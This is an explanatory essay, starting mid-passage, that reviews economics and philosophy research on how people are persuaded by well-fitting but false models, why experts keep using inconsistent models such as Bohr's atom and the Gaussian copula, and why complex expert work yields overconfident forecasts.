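Participants still preferred the best-fitting model when the experiment changed in other ways. When they had to press a key repeatedly to see each plan's implication, they looked at both in 84% of tasks, so they were not simply overlooking the alternative, but they still mostly followed the plan that fitted better. When the researchers added a third robot whose plan gave the correct Bayesian answer in one task, participants still followed the best-fitting robot more often. A listener who behaves like this ignores across-model uncertainty entirely, as experts often do with their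 own models, and becomes more certain than the evidence supports.

People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were less likely to rely on one model. Participants who consistently used Bayes' rule took more than three times as long, so people may rely on the best-fitting model partly to save effort.

### Stories for every outcome

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) asked how far a persuader could exploit beliefs that rise whatever the data turn out to be. The persuader in this theory speaks without knowing what the data will be, but can offer several models that contradict one another.

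Suppose a voter thinks a politician has a 70% chance of really winning an election. Before the vote, the politician says that the system is fair but that officials may have rigged it to report a defeat whatever happens. The voter then believes whichever model better fits the report. A reported victory has a 70% probability under the fair model and zero under the rigged one, so the voter accepts the result and becomes certain of the victory. A reported defeat has a 30% probability under the fair model and 100% under the rigged one, so the voter ignores the report and stays at 70%. The official result can therefore raise the voter's belief but never lower it. With a slightly different fraud story, in which officials are more likely to report a defeat when the politician has really won, a reported defeat would raise the voter's belief above 70%.

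Aina finds limits here too. The model meant for a defeat must not fit a victory better than the model meant for a victory does, and vice versa. The persuader has the most room to manipulate an undecided listener, and less as the listener's prior moves away from 50%. In a two-outcome case, the persuader can lead an undecided listener to any belief, whatever the data turn out to be.

An adviser uses the same method by telling a factory manager in January that a fall in output would prove the need for new presses, and in February that a rise would prove the value of investing in them. Each statement sounds reasonable when the figures match it, and the manager is unlikely to compare the two.

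### Advisers who adjust the whole story

Participants in the robot experiment had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to mislead them. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) studied advisers, some of whom had a financial reason to mislead investors. Each investor saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, at an unknown date. The investor had to estimate the probability of success under the new chief executive. An adviser sent the investor a message stating a date for the change and the probabilities of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more when the investor's estimate was high, some when it was low, and some when it was accurate. The investor did not know which kind of adviser had sent the message.

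Only the current probability of success mattered to the investor, but the advisers also adjusted the date of the change and the earlier probability. In one of Barron and Fries's illustrations, the chief executive really changed after year six, and the probability of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate might claim that the change came after year three and that the probability rose from 33% to 72%. The two false details make the 72% easier to believe, because the earlier date gives the new chief executive more of the good years and the lower starting probability fits the earlier failures.

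Investors moved further towards an adviser's claim when the adviser's story fitted the record better. This happened even in a treatment where both sides knew that the adviser had no extra information, so the advisers there influenced beliefs only through interpretation.

In another treatment, investors chose between an adviser's story and the process that had actually produced the data. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This suggests that a short record did little to help them tell the two apart, but it is not evidence that a false story beats the truth.

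When Barron and Fries had an adviser compete against a better-fitting story, the adviser told a story that fit better and exaggerated less, as the trade-off between fit and movement predicts. They also tested three changes to the experiment meant to protect investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

### Motives, priors and second opinions

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory depends on the assumption that the listener is naive in several ways, including ignoring the persuader's motives. They defend this by citing evidence that people respond too little to an adviser's incentives, and they also consider a listener who demands a better fit to the data from anyone with something to gain. Some misleading stories still persuade this more skeptical listener, who also responds less to all data, including data that a biased adviser has interpreted correctly. Experiments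 can test whether disclosing motives helps. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered one in which investors learn their adviser's incentives in every round.

The assumption that listeners have no prior over models matters more. In the startup example, it accounts for much of the gap between 80% and a sensible forecast. Real listeners often find a story far-fetched however well it fits, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that the theory could include a penalty for such stories. Aina and Schneider's results partly support the assumption. Participants knew that the two robots were equally likely, yet a third of the answers gave the worse-fitting plan no weight. Removing this information made almost no difference, and 44% of answers followed the best-fitting model either way. However, the researchers never made one robot much less likely than the other, so the experiments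 do not show how people treat a model that fits well but seems improbable from the start.

The listener also chooses one model instead of averaging several. Averaging protects a listener whose own default fits badly, because they keep some weight on it whatever the persuader says. But it makes a listener whose default fits perfectly easier to persuade, because they give some weight to a worse-fitting model they would otherwise have rejected.

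People may also use standards other than fit. Ambuehl and Thysen found that when people face competing causal explanations and cannot tell which is correct, most choose cautiously, by looking at the worst outcome that could follow. This held when the researchers tripled the stakes. Their participants chose actions, while Aina and Schneider's stated probabilities, so both results may be right. A manager might believe the bearing explanation and still audit the steel supplier, because ignoring bad steel would be the worse mistake.

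Finally, the theory assumes that listeners never think of a better model themselves. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) suggests why this may be realistic. A persuader with twenty facts has more than a million possible selections to choose from, and because each fact can change what the others mean, the persuader can't simply rank the facts and take the top few. Checking whether one selection supports the claim takes a single calculation. Wojtowicz proves that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but, most computer scientists believe, cannot always find one quickly. The proof concerns the worst case, and many real arguments are easy to construct. Still, it explains how someone can have all the facts and be persuaded by a selection of them that they would never have found.

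### Why a cause is easier to claim than to deny

In the cases so far, false models have won because the data were limited and noisy. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) instead considers a listener who sees the exact statistical relationship between any variables the persuader mentions, and who accepts a causal claim only if no other causal account of those variables fits the data. Even this listener can end up with a false belief, because the persuader chooses which variables to mention.

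In their example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay. Suppose that it does not, and that people with more ability and better social skills are more likely both to take an MBA and to earn more. The employee knows that people with MBAs tend to earn more, but suspects that this is because high earners tend to take the degree.

The school adds a third variable, job experience, which raises pay. Across the whole population, experience and MBAs are unrelated. This rules out the employee's suspicion that high pay leads people to take MBAs, because experience would then be related to MBAs too. Among people with equally high pay, however, experience and MBAs are related, because those with little experience must owe their pay to something else, such as the ability that also leads people to take the degree. The only account of these three variables that fits both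 facts is that experience and the MBA each raise pay. The employee therefore accepts a false account, although every figure the school gave was correct.

The employer, who would have to pay for the degree, tries to correct the mistake by mentioning ability. But among people of equal ability, those with an MBA still earn more because they tend to have better social skills, so the employee still believes that the degree helps. The relationship disappears only when the employer has named every common cause. This example has two, but a real case could have dozens. In general, Burkovskaya and Starkov show that a persuader can often convince people of a causal link by revealing at most two well-chosen variables, provided that suitable ones exist, while anyone who wants to dispel that belief must reveal all the common causes.

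The only lie their careful listener will never accept is a causal link that runs in the opposite direction to the real one. A careless listener, who adopts any account that the data do not contradict, will believe that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated, even if the account adds no extra variables.

The careful listener goes wrong by considering only the variables that someone has mentioned. An employee who asked what else might lead people both to take MBAs and to earn more would not have been misled, even without knowing the answer. The two factory experts likewise failed to think of the meter, the late shipment and the unrecorded holiday. The asymmetry would remain for anyone trying to correct the belief afterwards, because suspecting a hidden cause is much easier than proving that no direct effect is left once all the hidden causes are known.

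### Simple advice from honest experts

Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, considers an expert who, unlike the persuaders so far, wants the client to do the right thing, but who also cares about seeming competent. The expert can say "do it", or can add a condition, such as "do it if this symptom appears". The condition improves the advice only if the expert is competent, and neither the expert nor the client knows whether that is so.

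Suppose that simple advice is right half the time, and that conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and half the time from an incompetent one. If the expert has a 50% chance of being competent, the conditional advice is right 70% of the time overall, which is better for the client. It also tests the expert's competence. If the advice turns out right, the probability that the expert is competent rises to 64%, and if it turns out wrong, the probability falls to 17%. Simple advice leaves the probability at 50% either way, because competent and incompetent experts are equally likely to be right when they give it.

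If the client keeps the expert only while that probability is at least 50%, the expert loses the job 30% of the time after giving conditional advice and never after giving simple advice. In this example, an expert who values the job at more than two-thirds of the value of giving correct advice once will leave the condition out. Experts who gain more from being right than they lose from being wrong will include it. A client can remove the temptation to leave it out by deciding in advance to keep the expert, or to let them go, whatever happens.

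Davies presents a theoretical argument without data. The motivating example is public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the relevant conditions were uncertain and the public could not know which ones an official had left out. Davies assumes that clients have no trouble with detail, to show that experts might simplify even then. In practice, some experts surely simplify because their listeners would otherwise get lost, and a client cannot easily tell this reason from the one Davies describes.

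Simple advice is not evidence that the expert's own model is simple, or that a simple model is right. An engineer who tells a factory manager to replace a bearing may believe that this will help only if the vibration readings are above a certain level. The manager hears only one cause and one remedy, so if output stays low after the repair, the manager hasn't been told to check whether the readings met that condition.

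## Why do people keep using a model they know to be inconsistent?

People also keep using models they know to be inconsistent, unlike the listeners in the last section, who could not see what was wrong with a model. Physicists did this with an early theory of the atom, and banks did it with a formula for pricing debt. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the users think the model is good for.

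### What a contradiction commits people to

In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, a result logicians call explosion. Suppose the factory expert's report implies that the press stood idle for thirty hours in March, and also that it did not, because it stood idle for only ten. From the first claim, it follows that either the press stood idle for thirty hours or the mayor owns the steel supplier. The second claim rules out the thirty hours, so the mayor must own the steel supplier. The same steps also prove that the mayor does not own it.

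A contradictory report entails every claim, so it entails the fall in output but would also have entailed a rise. Its probability is zero, and further evidence cannot raise it because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

A manager who calls the report 70% plausible may mean that it is useful because it leads them to check the bearing first. They may instead be rating a repaired version that uses one idle time throughout, or a single claim, such as that the bearing is worn, which could be true whatever the idle time was. Any of these can be reasonable, but if the manager means none of them, the rating is a mistake.

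The probabilities assigned to repaired versions of a report, or to its separate parts, must still follow the rules of probability. If a version with thirty hours has a probability of 15% and a version with ten hours has 40%, the chance that one of them is right is 55%. A manager who finds each version 70% plausible has also made a mistake, even without rating the contradictory report as a whole, because the two versions cannot both be true and their probabilities add up to 140%.

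### The atom that should have collapsed

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain allowed orbits, which he calculated with classical mechanics. The electron emits light only when it jumps to a lower orbit, and the energy it loses determines the light's colour. Freeing the electron from orbit number n takes 13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second therefore releases 13.6 × (1/4 – 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, which matches the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

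In classical electrodynamics, however, an accelerating charged particle always emits light, and a circling particle is always accelerating, so the electron should lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr postulated that it does not. Yet physicists went on using classical electrodynamics for the light once it had left the atom, as the philosopher Vickers describes in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*.

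Philosophers disagree about whether this makes Bohr's theory contradictory. Some say the theory needs only electric charge and the law of attraction between charges, so the conflict is between two theories that physicists used side by side. Vickers thinks the dispute is mostly about what to call "the theory". The more useful questions are whether anyone believed all the conflicting claims, and how people reasoned with them.

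According to Vickers, the physicists did not believe all of the model's assumptions. Those who took the new postulates seriously came to treat classical electrodynamics as an approximation to a theory that nobody had found yet. They still calculated with the classical equations as if they were exact, but they trusted each result less than the premises and checked that it made sense and agreed with experiment before accepting it. This caution was necessary because valid reasoning from nearly true premises can lead to conclusions that are far from true. If a derivation had ended in a contradiction, they would have gone back to claims they trusted more, so there was never a practical danger that they would use the contradiction to prove anything at all.

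*Chunk and permeate II* (Brown and Priest, 2015) formalizes this kind of reasoning. The reasoner divides the premises into consistent chunks and lets only certain results pass between them. For example, the frequency of the light could pass from the chunk about orbits to the chunk about classical light, but the rule that circling charges radiate would stay out of the chunk about orbits.

Vickers's example from optics shows the same restriction more clearly. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a formula for the brightness of light beyond a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light in the hole behaves as if the screen were absent, and that there is no light immediately behind the screen. The formula made very successful predictions. Ten years later Henri Poincaré pointed out that it contradicts both assumptions, because the values it gives in the hole and just behind the screen differ from the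 ones Kirchhoff assumed. Physicists kept using the formula and ignored what it implied at those places.

Physicists who thought highly of Bohr's atom could therefore pass the test, because they valued it as a tool and expected someone to repair it. Kragh (2013) reports in *The many faces of the Bohr atom* that Bohr himself saw the 1913 model as preliminary and began modifying it at once. These physicists would have been less justified in concluding from the model's successes that its assumptions were nearly true. For example, the model predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium, but Vickers argues in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* that it would be hard to explain this success by the truth or near-truth of the assumptions.

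The history of physics also offers fewer examples of contradictory models than people often suppose. Vickers's book *Understanding Inconsistent Science* examines eight famous cases, but Bangu (2014) counts only two in a review of the book where the claims entail a contradiction. The clearer one is a later version of Bohr's theory that included the adiabatic principle, a rule about what happens to allowed orbits when conditions change slowly. Wolfgang Pauli derived a contradiction from this principle and Bohr's postulates. Vickers (2008) had earlier concluded that Bohr's theory was consistent until physicists introduced the principle in 1917.

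### One pool of debt, several correlations

The banks' contradiction was easier to see. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses when borrowers default, and the next loses money only after the lowest is wiped out. Investors in lower tranches earn more interest for taking more risk.

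The value of each tranche depends heavily on whether borrowers tend to default together. Suppose a very large pool contains equal loans, each with a 2% chance of defaulting and paying back nothing, and the lowest tranche covers the first 3% of losses.

| Tranche | Expected loss if defaults are independent | Expected loss if all borrowers default together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (first 3% of losses) | 67% | 2% |
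| All higher tranches | 0% | 2% |

If defaults are independent, the pool loses almost exactly 2%, which is two-thirds of the lowest tranche. If the borrowers all default together, there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance that every tranche loses everything. The average loss on the pool is the same in both cases, but correlation moves some of it from the lowest tranche to the higher ones.

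The Gaussian copula is a family of models for calculating these losses at correlations in between. It links the borrowers' separate chances of default through a multivariate version of the bell curve. From 2003–4, banks traded standard tranches with public prices, so they could run the model backwards to find the correlation that matched each price. The correlation describes the companies in the pool, so every tranche should have given the same figure. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports that they never did. The highest tranches always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones, which traders called the correlation skew.

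Running the model backwards from market prices gave two correlations for some tranches and none for others. MacKenzie and Spears describe in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* how a team at the bank J.P. Morgan avoided this problem with a method known as base correlation. A trader values the tranche covering losses from 3% to 6% as the difference between a tranche covering 0–6% and one covering 0–3%, using a different correlation for each. The model then matched market prices exactly, but only by giving the same companies several correlations at once.

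### Why the banks kept it

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in the market, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build financial models. Eight quants were interviewed before the 2007–8 financial crisis, and five of them gave an opinion of the copula. All five mentioned the skew, and four were negative about the model, including three who had helped to develop it. One called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". Five people are a small sample, and a smaller crisis in 2005 may have influenced them, but they were not criticising the model with hindsight about 2008.

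Until about 2005, the quants had no adequate alternative. Better models then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had adopted one, and the copula was still dominant when they wrote in 2013.

Traders kept using the model partly because it helped them communicate. Two CDOs can differ in so many ways that their prices are hard to compare, but the model converts each price into an implied correlation, which traders could discuss. If two traders agreed on a deal in the evening, the prices of the underlying debts might change by morning, so they could agree on a correlation of 12% and work out the price the next day. This works only if both sides use nearly the same model, whatever they think of it.

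But communication explains only part of the model's survival. Different banks' software could turn the same correlation into prices that differed slightly, but enough to matter. J.P. Morgan proposed that everyone quote prices using a simpler version of the model, but rivals said this meant J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model. By 2006 traders were giving up quoting the standard tranches in correlations, though they still used correlation to negotiate more complex deals.

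MacKenzie and Spears give more weight to bonuses and risk control. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 that the bank values at 95. If the bank can record the profit of 5 immediately, all of it counts towards this year's bonus. If the bank has to spread the profit over the life of the deal, only 0.5 counts each year, and the trader will probably have left before the end. The energy company Enron had recorded such profits freely, and after it collapsed in 2001, regulators and auditors wanted evidence that the profits were real. Auditors accepted correlations that came from market prices through the standard model. They also wanted evidence that the trader had hedged the deal by offsetting its risks with other trades, which the bank's risk controllers judged with the same model.

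A quant with a better model would therefore have had trouble using it. The correct hedges would have looked wrong to the risk controllers, and the position could have lost money for years because everyone else still set prices with the copula. J.P. Morgan's own team developed base correlation, but the bank didn't switch to it until a year later, and did so because everyone else was using it. One interviewee explained that traders need to know tomorrow's price, and the model that everyone uses is a good guide to it.

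In terms of the test, these quants were rating the model's usefulness. They did not think the companies really had several correlations at once.

### Were the users naive?

Salmon (2009) gives the popular account of the copula, which is different, in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*. He describes a formula so profitable that people largely ignored warnings about its limits until it helped to bring down the financial system. MacKenzie and Spears reject the idea that bankers were "model dopes" who accepted whatever the model produced. They also argue that the copula did its worst damage elsewhere.

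The banks' specialists in corporate CDOs lost large sums in the crisis, but not enough to destroy a global bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs that pooled securities backed by mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to riskier borrowers). Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion. Credit rating agencies had rated them with simpler versions of the copula. One agency, Standard & Poor's, used a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same value it used for companies in one industry. Estimates of how often mortgages would default came mostly from data for years when house prices were rising.

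The main fault here was inaccurate inputs, not the correlation skew, and the people who exploited that fault were not naive. Some interviewees had used software to find the highest-paying securities that would still give most of a CDO the top rating, AAA. This made the ratings less accurate, because it filled the pools with the risks that the agencies' models underestimated.

The evidence that people weren't naive about the models is strongest for the specialists who built and used them. Other people relied on the ratings without examining them. A senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which correlation model the firm had used, because it had none of its own. After the 2005 crisis, a banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". An expert's doubts about a model are easily lost when other users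 receive only its output.

### Using a model without believing it

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) offers a defence for people who use models they do not believe. He argued that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about what people can observe, and committing to work with it. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons in this sense without believing that electrons exist.

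L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance differently in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people cannot turn on or off at will, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise, which they can adopt for a particular purpose. A defence lawyer preparing a case can accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it.

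Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that some falsehoods help people to understand the world. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules take up no space and never attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the model shows how pressure depends on temperature and volume. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", and accepts them when the difference from the truth is small enough to ignore for the purpose at hand.

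These defences work better for models that are false but coherent than for models that contradict themselves. Van Fraassen's defence cannot apply to a contradictory model as a whole, because a contradiction entails every claim, including false ones about what people can observe. Cohen's has a similar difficulty, because he held that people who accept some premises are committed to the consequences they can see. Someone who accepts two conflicting premises therefore has to keep them for separate tasks, as the physicists did with the orbits and the light. Elgin's defence can cover each half of a contradiction if each half is close enough to the truth for its task.

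The early calculus suggests a practical limit on using inconsistent models. To find the slope of a curve, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz divided by a tiny quantity, which therefore could not be zero, and then treated it as zero in the last step. Bangu reports Vickers's view that the method was harmless as a recipe because it never gave wrong results or different answers to the same question. The factory expert's report gives different figures for the idle time. If using a single figure would change its conclusion, the report is not a useful falsehood.

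Traders using the copula model applied several correlations to one pool, but market prices fixed each of them, so a trader could not pick whichever figure suited the argument. This made the model a reasonable way to keep prices consistent with one another, but it gave little reason to believe what the model implied about the companies.

Saying that a model is only a convention nobody believes is also no defence when someone needs its result to be true. A trader may need only a price that other traders will accept, but a pension fund that buys a tranche because of its AAA rating needs the chance of default to be low. Likewise, a physicist can use Bohr's atom to calculate a colour without believing the model, but an expert who tells a manager that the bearing caused the fall is asking the manager to believe it.

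### Conflicts that people overlook

All of this assumes that users know about the conflict. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, studied which conflicts people notice. In a Zurich laboratory, 414 people chose how much to invest by following one of two advisers. The advisers had different causal accounts of how the investment affected the payoff through two other quantities. Participants could view up to 18 charts showing which quantities rose and fell together, and whether they still did when a third stayed fixed. Nobody told them how the charts related to the accounts.

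Suppose an adviser tells the factory manager that training staff prevents breakdowns, that fewer breakdowns raise output, and that training affects output in no other way. The records could conflict with this account in several places:

- Training and breakdowns may be unrelated, although the adviser says that one directly affects the other.
- Training and output may be unrelated, although the account links them through breakdowns.
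- Training and output may still be related among months with equal numbers of breakdowns, although the account leaves no other route between them.

About three-fifths of participants could use all such conflicts to reject a wrong account, although they still seemed to choose at random in roughly a fifth to a quarter of rounds. Another 24% noticed only some kinds of conflict. Most of this group missed conflicts that appear only when a third quantity stays fixed, and some noticed a conflict only when it concerned a direct cause. The remaining 17.5% made no consistent use of the charts. Tripling the payments did not help, which suggests that participants lacked ability rather than effort.

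In some rounds both accounts were wrong. Participants spent longer on these choices, an average of 68 seconds instead of 50, and opened slightly more charts, so many seem to have realised that neither account fitted. They still had to pick one, and when one account had fewer conflicts with the data, between 57% and 69% chose it.

Counting conflicts is a sensible rule, but it does not measure how much each one matters. In one round, the best investment was about 78. The account with fewer conflicts recommended 8 and the other recommended 36, yet about 60% of participants followed the first. A manager could make the same mistake by preferring a report with one contradiction to a report with five, if the one contradiction concerns the figure the decision depends on.

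In this experiment, the accounts conflicted with the data, not with themselves. Noticing that a report gives two different idle times takes no statistics, but the reader has to remember the first figure and realise that the second refers to the same thing. The experiment also made checking unusually easy, because its charts had no noise and were always one click away, so people probably miss more conflicts outside the laboratory.

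### What remains after people reject a story

Even if the manager notices the two idle times and decides to disregard the report, it may still have some influence. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tested this online with 1,500 people. Participants guessed what percentage of analysts' evaluations of a made-up company were positive. They knew that every percentage was equally likely, so a sensible first guess was 50%. They then saw one analyst's recommendation, which in half the cases came with a story, such as a paragraph praising the company's leaders.

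Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about a different company. After making a guess, they learned whether the analyst had meant another company and guessed again. If so, the recommendation and the story were both worthless, and the guess should have returned to 50%.

After a bare recommendation, the final guess was still 1.3 points away from 50% in the direction of the recommendation. After a recommendation with a story, it was 4.2 points away. These shifts are small, but there should have been no shift, and the stories were short and about companies that did not exist.

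| Version of the experiment | Extra effect of the story (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 |
| Notice of irrelevance on the same screen as the guess | 2.2 |
| Participants confirm that they have read the notice | 4.4 |
| Participants know of the irrelevance before seeing the story | 3.1 |
| Neutral story instead of praise or criticism | 0.9 (not reliably different from zero) |

The story affected people even when they knew from the start that it concerned another company, so they had not simply missed the correction. When it described the company's offices and products without praise or criticism, it had little or no effect, so detail alone did not sway them.

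Musolff and colleagues propose that a story makes people imagine similar companies, which changes their starting point before they consider the evidence. When they learn that the evidence is irrelevant, they can disregard it but cannot undo the change in their starting point. In a further experiment, participants pictured the company more vividly after an irrelevant story (3.7 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). When they described it aloud, their tone of voice followed the story's praise or criticism more closely. These results fit the explanation but do not show that the vivid picture caused the change in belief.

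A contradictory model, unlike an irrelevant story, may still be partly true. A manager who rejects the report may reasonably keep suspecting the bearing because of the maintenance records. But a vivid picture, like a feeling of clarity, can persist after the reasons for believing it are gone. The experiment suggests that some of the manager's remaining suspicion may come from having pictured the worn bearing grinding to a halt, and that part is unjustified.

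Participants were more confident in their guesses after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant bare recommendations (41.6 against 37.6 out of 100), although those guesses were further from the right answer. In two versions of the experiment, Musolff and colleagues asked people whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among those who said no, guesses still moved by about one point, roughly a quarter of the average shift across all participants. Most of the effect came from people who admitted using the story, so they knew it had influenced them and still had not corrected for it.

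## Why does complex expert work produce too much confidence?

A report can have consistent figures and correct arithmetic and still be far too confident. Experts often report the uncertainty within their model but leave out across-model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model is the right one. Further work on the model can make the overconfidence worse, because it reduces the uncertainty they report but may barely affect the uncertainty they leave out.

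### Two credible models

Suppose the factory manager wants a forecast of next month's output. One engineer's model gives 100 tonnes, and an equally credible rival model gives 120. Each model's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. The engineer therefore reports a 95% interval of about 90 to 110 tonnes.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it splits into two parts:

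total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' forecasts

The within-model variance is 5², or 25. The two forecasts are each 10 away from their average of 110, so the across-model variance is 10², or 100. The total variance is 125, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2, compared with the 5 the engineer reported.

The interval contains the actual output 95% of the time if the engineer's model is right, but only 2% of the time if the rival model is right. Because the models are equally credible, the interval has about a 49% chance of containing the actual output. An interval with a 95% chance would run from about 92 to 128 tonnes.

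| Rival's forecast | True standard deviation | How often the engineer's 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 105 | 5.6 | 89% |
| 110 | 7.1 | 72% |
| 120 | 11.2 | 49% |
| 140 | 20.6 | 48% |

The engineer's interval becomes less reliable as the rival model's estimate moves further from the engineer's. A difference of one standard deviation matters little. At four standard deviations, the interval almost always misses the true value if the rival is right. Larger differences hardly reduce its reliability further, because the interval is still as reliable as claimed if the engineer's model is right. A rival can matter even if it is less credible than the engineer's model. If a rival that gives 120 has only a 10% chance of being right, the engineer's 95% interval contains the true value 86% of the time.

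Now suppose both engineers spend another month improving their models with better sensors and more detailed equations, and each halves the reported standard deviation to 2.5 tonnes. The first engineer's interval shrinks to 95–105 tonnes. But if their forecasts haven't changed, the true standard deviation falls only from 11.2 to 10.3 tonnes, so the manager knows almost nothing more about next month's output.

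### Assumptions that feel like facts

Augenblick, Backus and colleagues (2025), in *Real and Assumed Information*, explain why a sensible person might report 5 instead of 11.2. Nobody can list every plausible interpretation of a dataset, let alone work out how probable each one is. People therefore adopt assumptions that could be true and reason correctly from them, as if they had observed them to be true. The paper's term for this extra, imaginary evidence is "assumed information".

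*Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* (Little, Moore and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when many people each rely on one model, chosen independently with a probability equal to its chance of being true. In a large group of engineers, half would forecast 100 tonnes and half 120, so their forecasts would have a variance of 100. Each engineer would report a variance of 25 when the total is 125, understating it by 100. Disagreement, overprecision and across-model variance are therefore equal. An outsider who cannot examine any of the models could estimate the variance each expert has left out from how far the experts' forecasts differ.

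That only works if the experts choose their models independently. If all the engineers had trained under the same professor and used the 100-tonne model, they would agree perfectly, and their estimates would still all be too precise by the same amount.

Missing variance accounts for only part of the extra error, because an engineer who picks one model also centres the forecast in the wrong place. Measured from 100 tonnes, the average squared error is 225, which is 200 more than the engineer reported. *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project*, the plan for the experiment that tested the theory, predicts that the extra error will be twice the missing variance.

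The *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024) describes an experiment that showed 600 people scatterplots of sales over time and asked them to predict sales in a later month and say how uncertain they were. Some plots included the true trend line, which removed uncertainty about the model, while others left people to imagine the line. The month to predict was either near or far away.

A small error in a line's slope causes a larger forecast error the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose the dots scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5, the line's starting level is known, and its slope is estimated from dots for months 1 to 5. The correct standard deviation for a forecast is then 6.4 for month 6 and 14.4 for month 20. Someone who imagines one line and allows only for the scatter will put it at 5 for both months.

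Little and colleagues report that people's stated uncertainty responded more to the scatter in the data than to uncertainty about the line. Overprecision and disagreement both rose with uncertainty about the line. According to a later summary of *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*, different people focused on different plausible models but estimated uncertainty reasonably given the model they had chosen.

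Most of those participants were presumably not experts, but the same paper examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The economists' forecasts were overprecise, and more so on problems where they disagreed more. This fits the theory, though some quantities may be harder to forecast, which could increase both disagreement and overprecision.

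A post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, adds that forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors, on average, for horizons of up to a year but not for longer ones. Neglecting across-model uncertainty could produce this pattern, since two models of the economy may agree about next quarter and differ widely about the year after next. The finding also limits the theory, because experts who frequently make short-range forecasts can be well calibrated.

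Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they lack knowledge but do not know how to widen their estimates to reflect it, so "forgetting" the other models may be the wrong description of what people do. Whole scientific disciplines have a similar difficulty. Simmonds, Adjei, Andersen and other colleagues audited how seven scientific fields report the uncertainty in their models and found that none fully considered every source of it.

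### When new information should lower confidence

New data makes people surer on average, but Augenblick and colleagues show that learning about a new model typically makes them less sure.

In a factory version of their example, the manager starts with a 50% belief that the bearing is worn and will hear from two inspectors. One is right 80% of the time and the other guesses at random, but nobody knows which is which. Inspector A reports that the bearing is worn. A manager who assumes A is reliable becomes 80% confident that it is worn, while one who assumes B is reliable ignores A and stays at 50%.

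Suppose each manager then realises that the other assumption is equally plausible. Both should move to 65%. The manager who trusted A becomes less sure and the manager who trusted B becomes surer, but on average they become less certain. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of a belief p is p × (1 – p), and its average across the two managers rises from 0.205 to 0.228. Hearing B's report instead, with no change in assumptions, would have lowered the average to 0.16.

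A manager whose confidence drops after hearing a second expert may have learned something valuable. A persuader has no reason to supply information that lowers confidence, and a listener who adopts whichever model fits best ignores it.

The example also shows why two honest experts can share all their evidence without agreeing. Suppose one trusts A, the other trusts B, and the inspectors disagree. Telling each other what A and B said changes nothing, because each expert already thinks they hold the report that matters. They also have to explain why they trust their inspector. They will tend to grow more confident if they exchange only facts that both know how to interpret, and less confident if they exchange assumptions.

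### Acting on one model while believing in two

In this theory, people fail to consider other models. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) told people exactly what the two possible models were, but many still acted on only one, especially when the models were hard to use.

Participants estimated the values of eight made-up companies. A coin flip had decided which of two formulas gave the true values. One used the competence of the chief executive (C) and the supporting staff (S):

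value = C × S – C – S + 10

The other used the number of products (P) and the research cost (R):

value = P × (10 – R) + R – P

Participants then received a hint about which formula was correct, and they knew that the hint was right 65% of the time.

Take a company with C = 9, S = 8, P = 5 and R = 4. The formula about the chief executive gives 65 and the one about products gives 29. If the hint favours the chief executive, the best estimate is 65% × 65 + 35% × 29, or about 52. Someone who treats the hint as certain would estimate 65.

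Half the participants had to work out both values themselves. The others had an easier version, in which they saw the two values and only had to weigh them. Among people who had shown they could do the sums, 80% of the estimates in the harder version matched the favoured formula exactly, compared with 59% in the easier version. Participants in the harder version spent about 14 seconds looking at the favoured formula's inputs and 3 seconds at the other's. Most of them seem to have done only one calculation.

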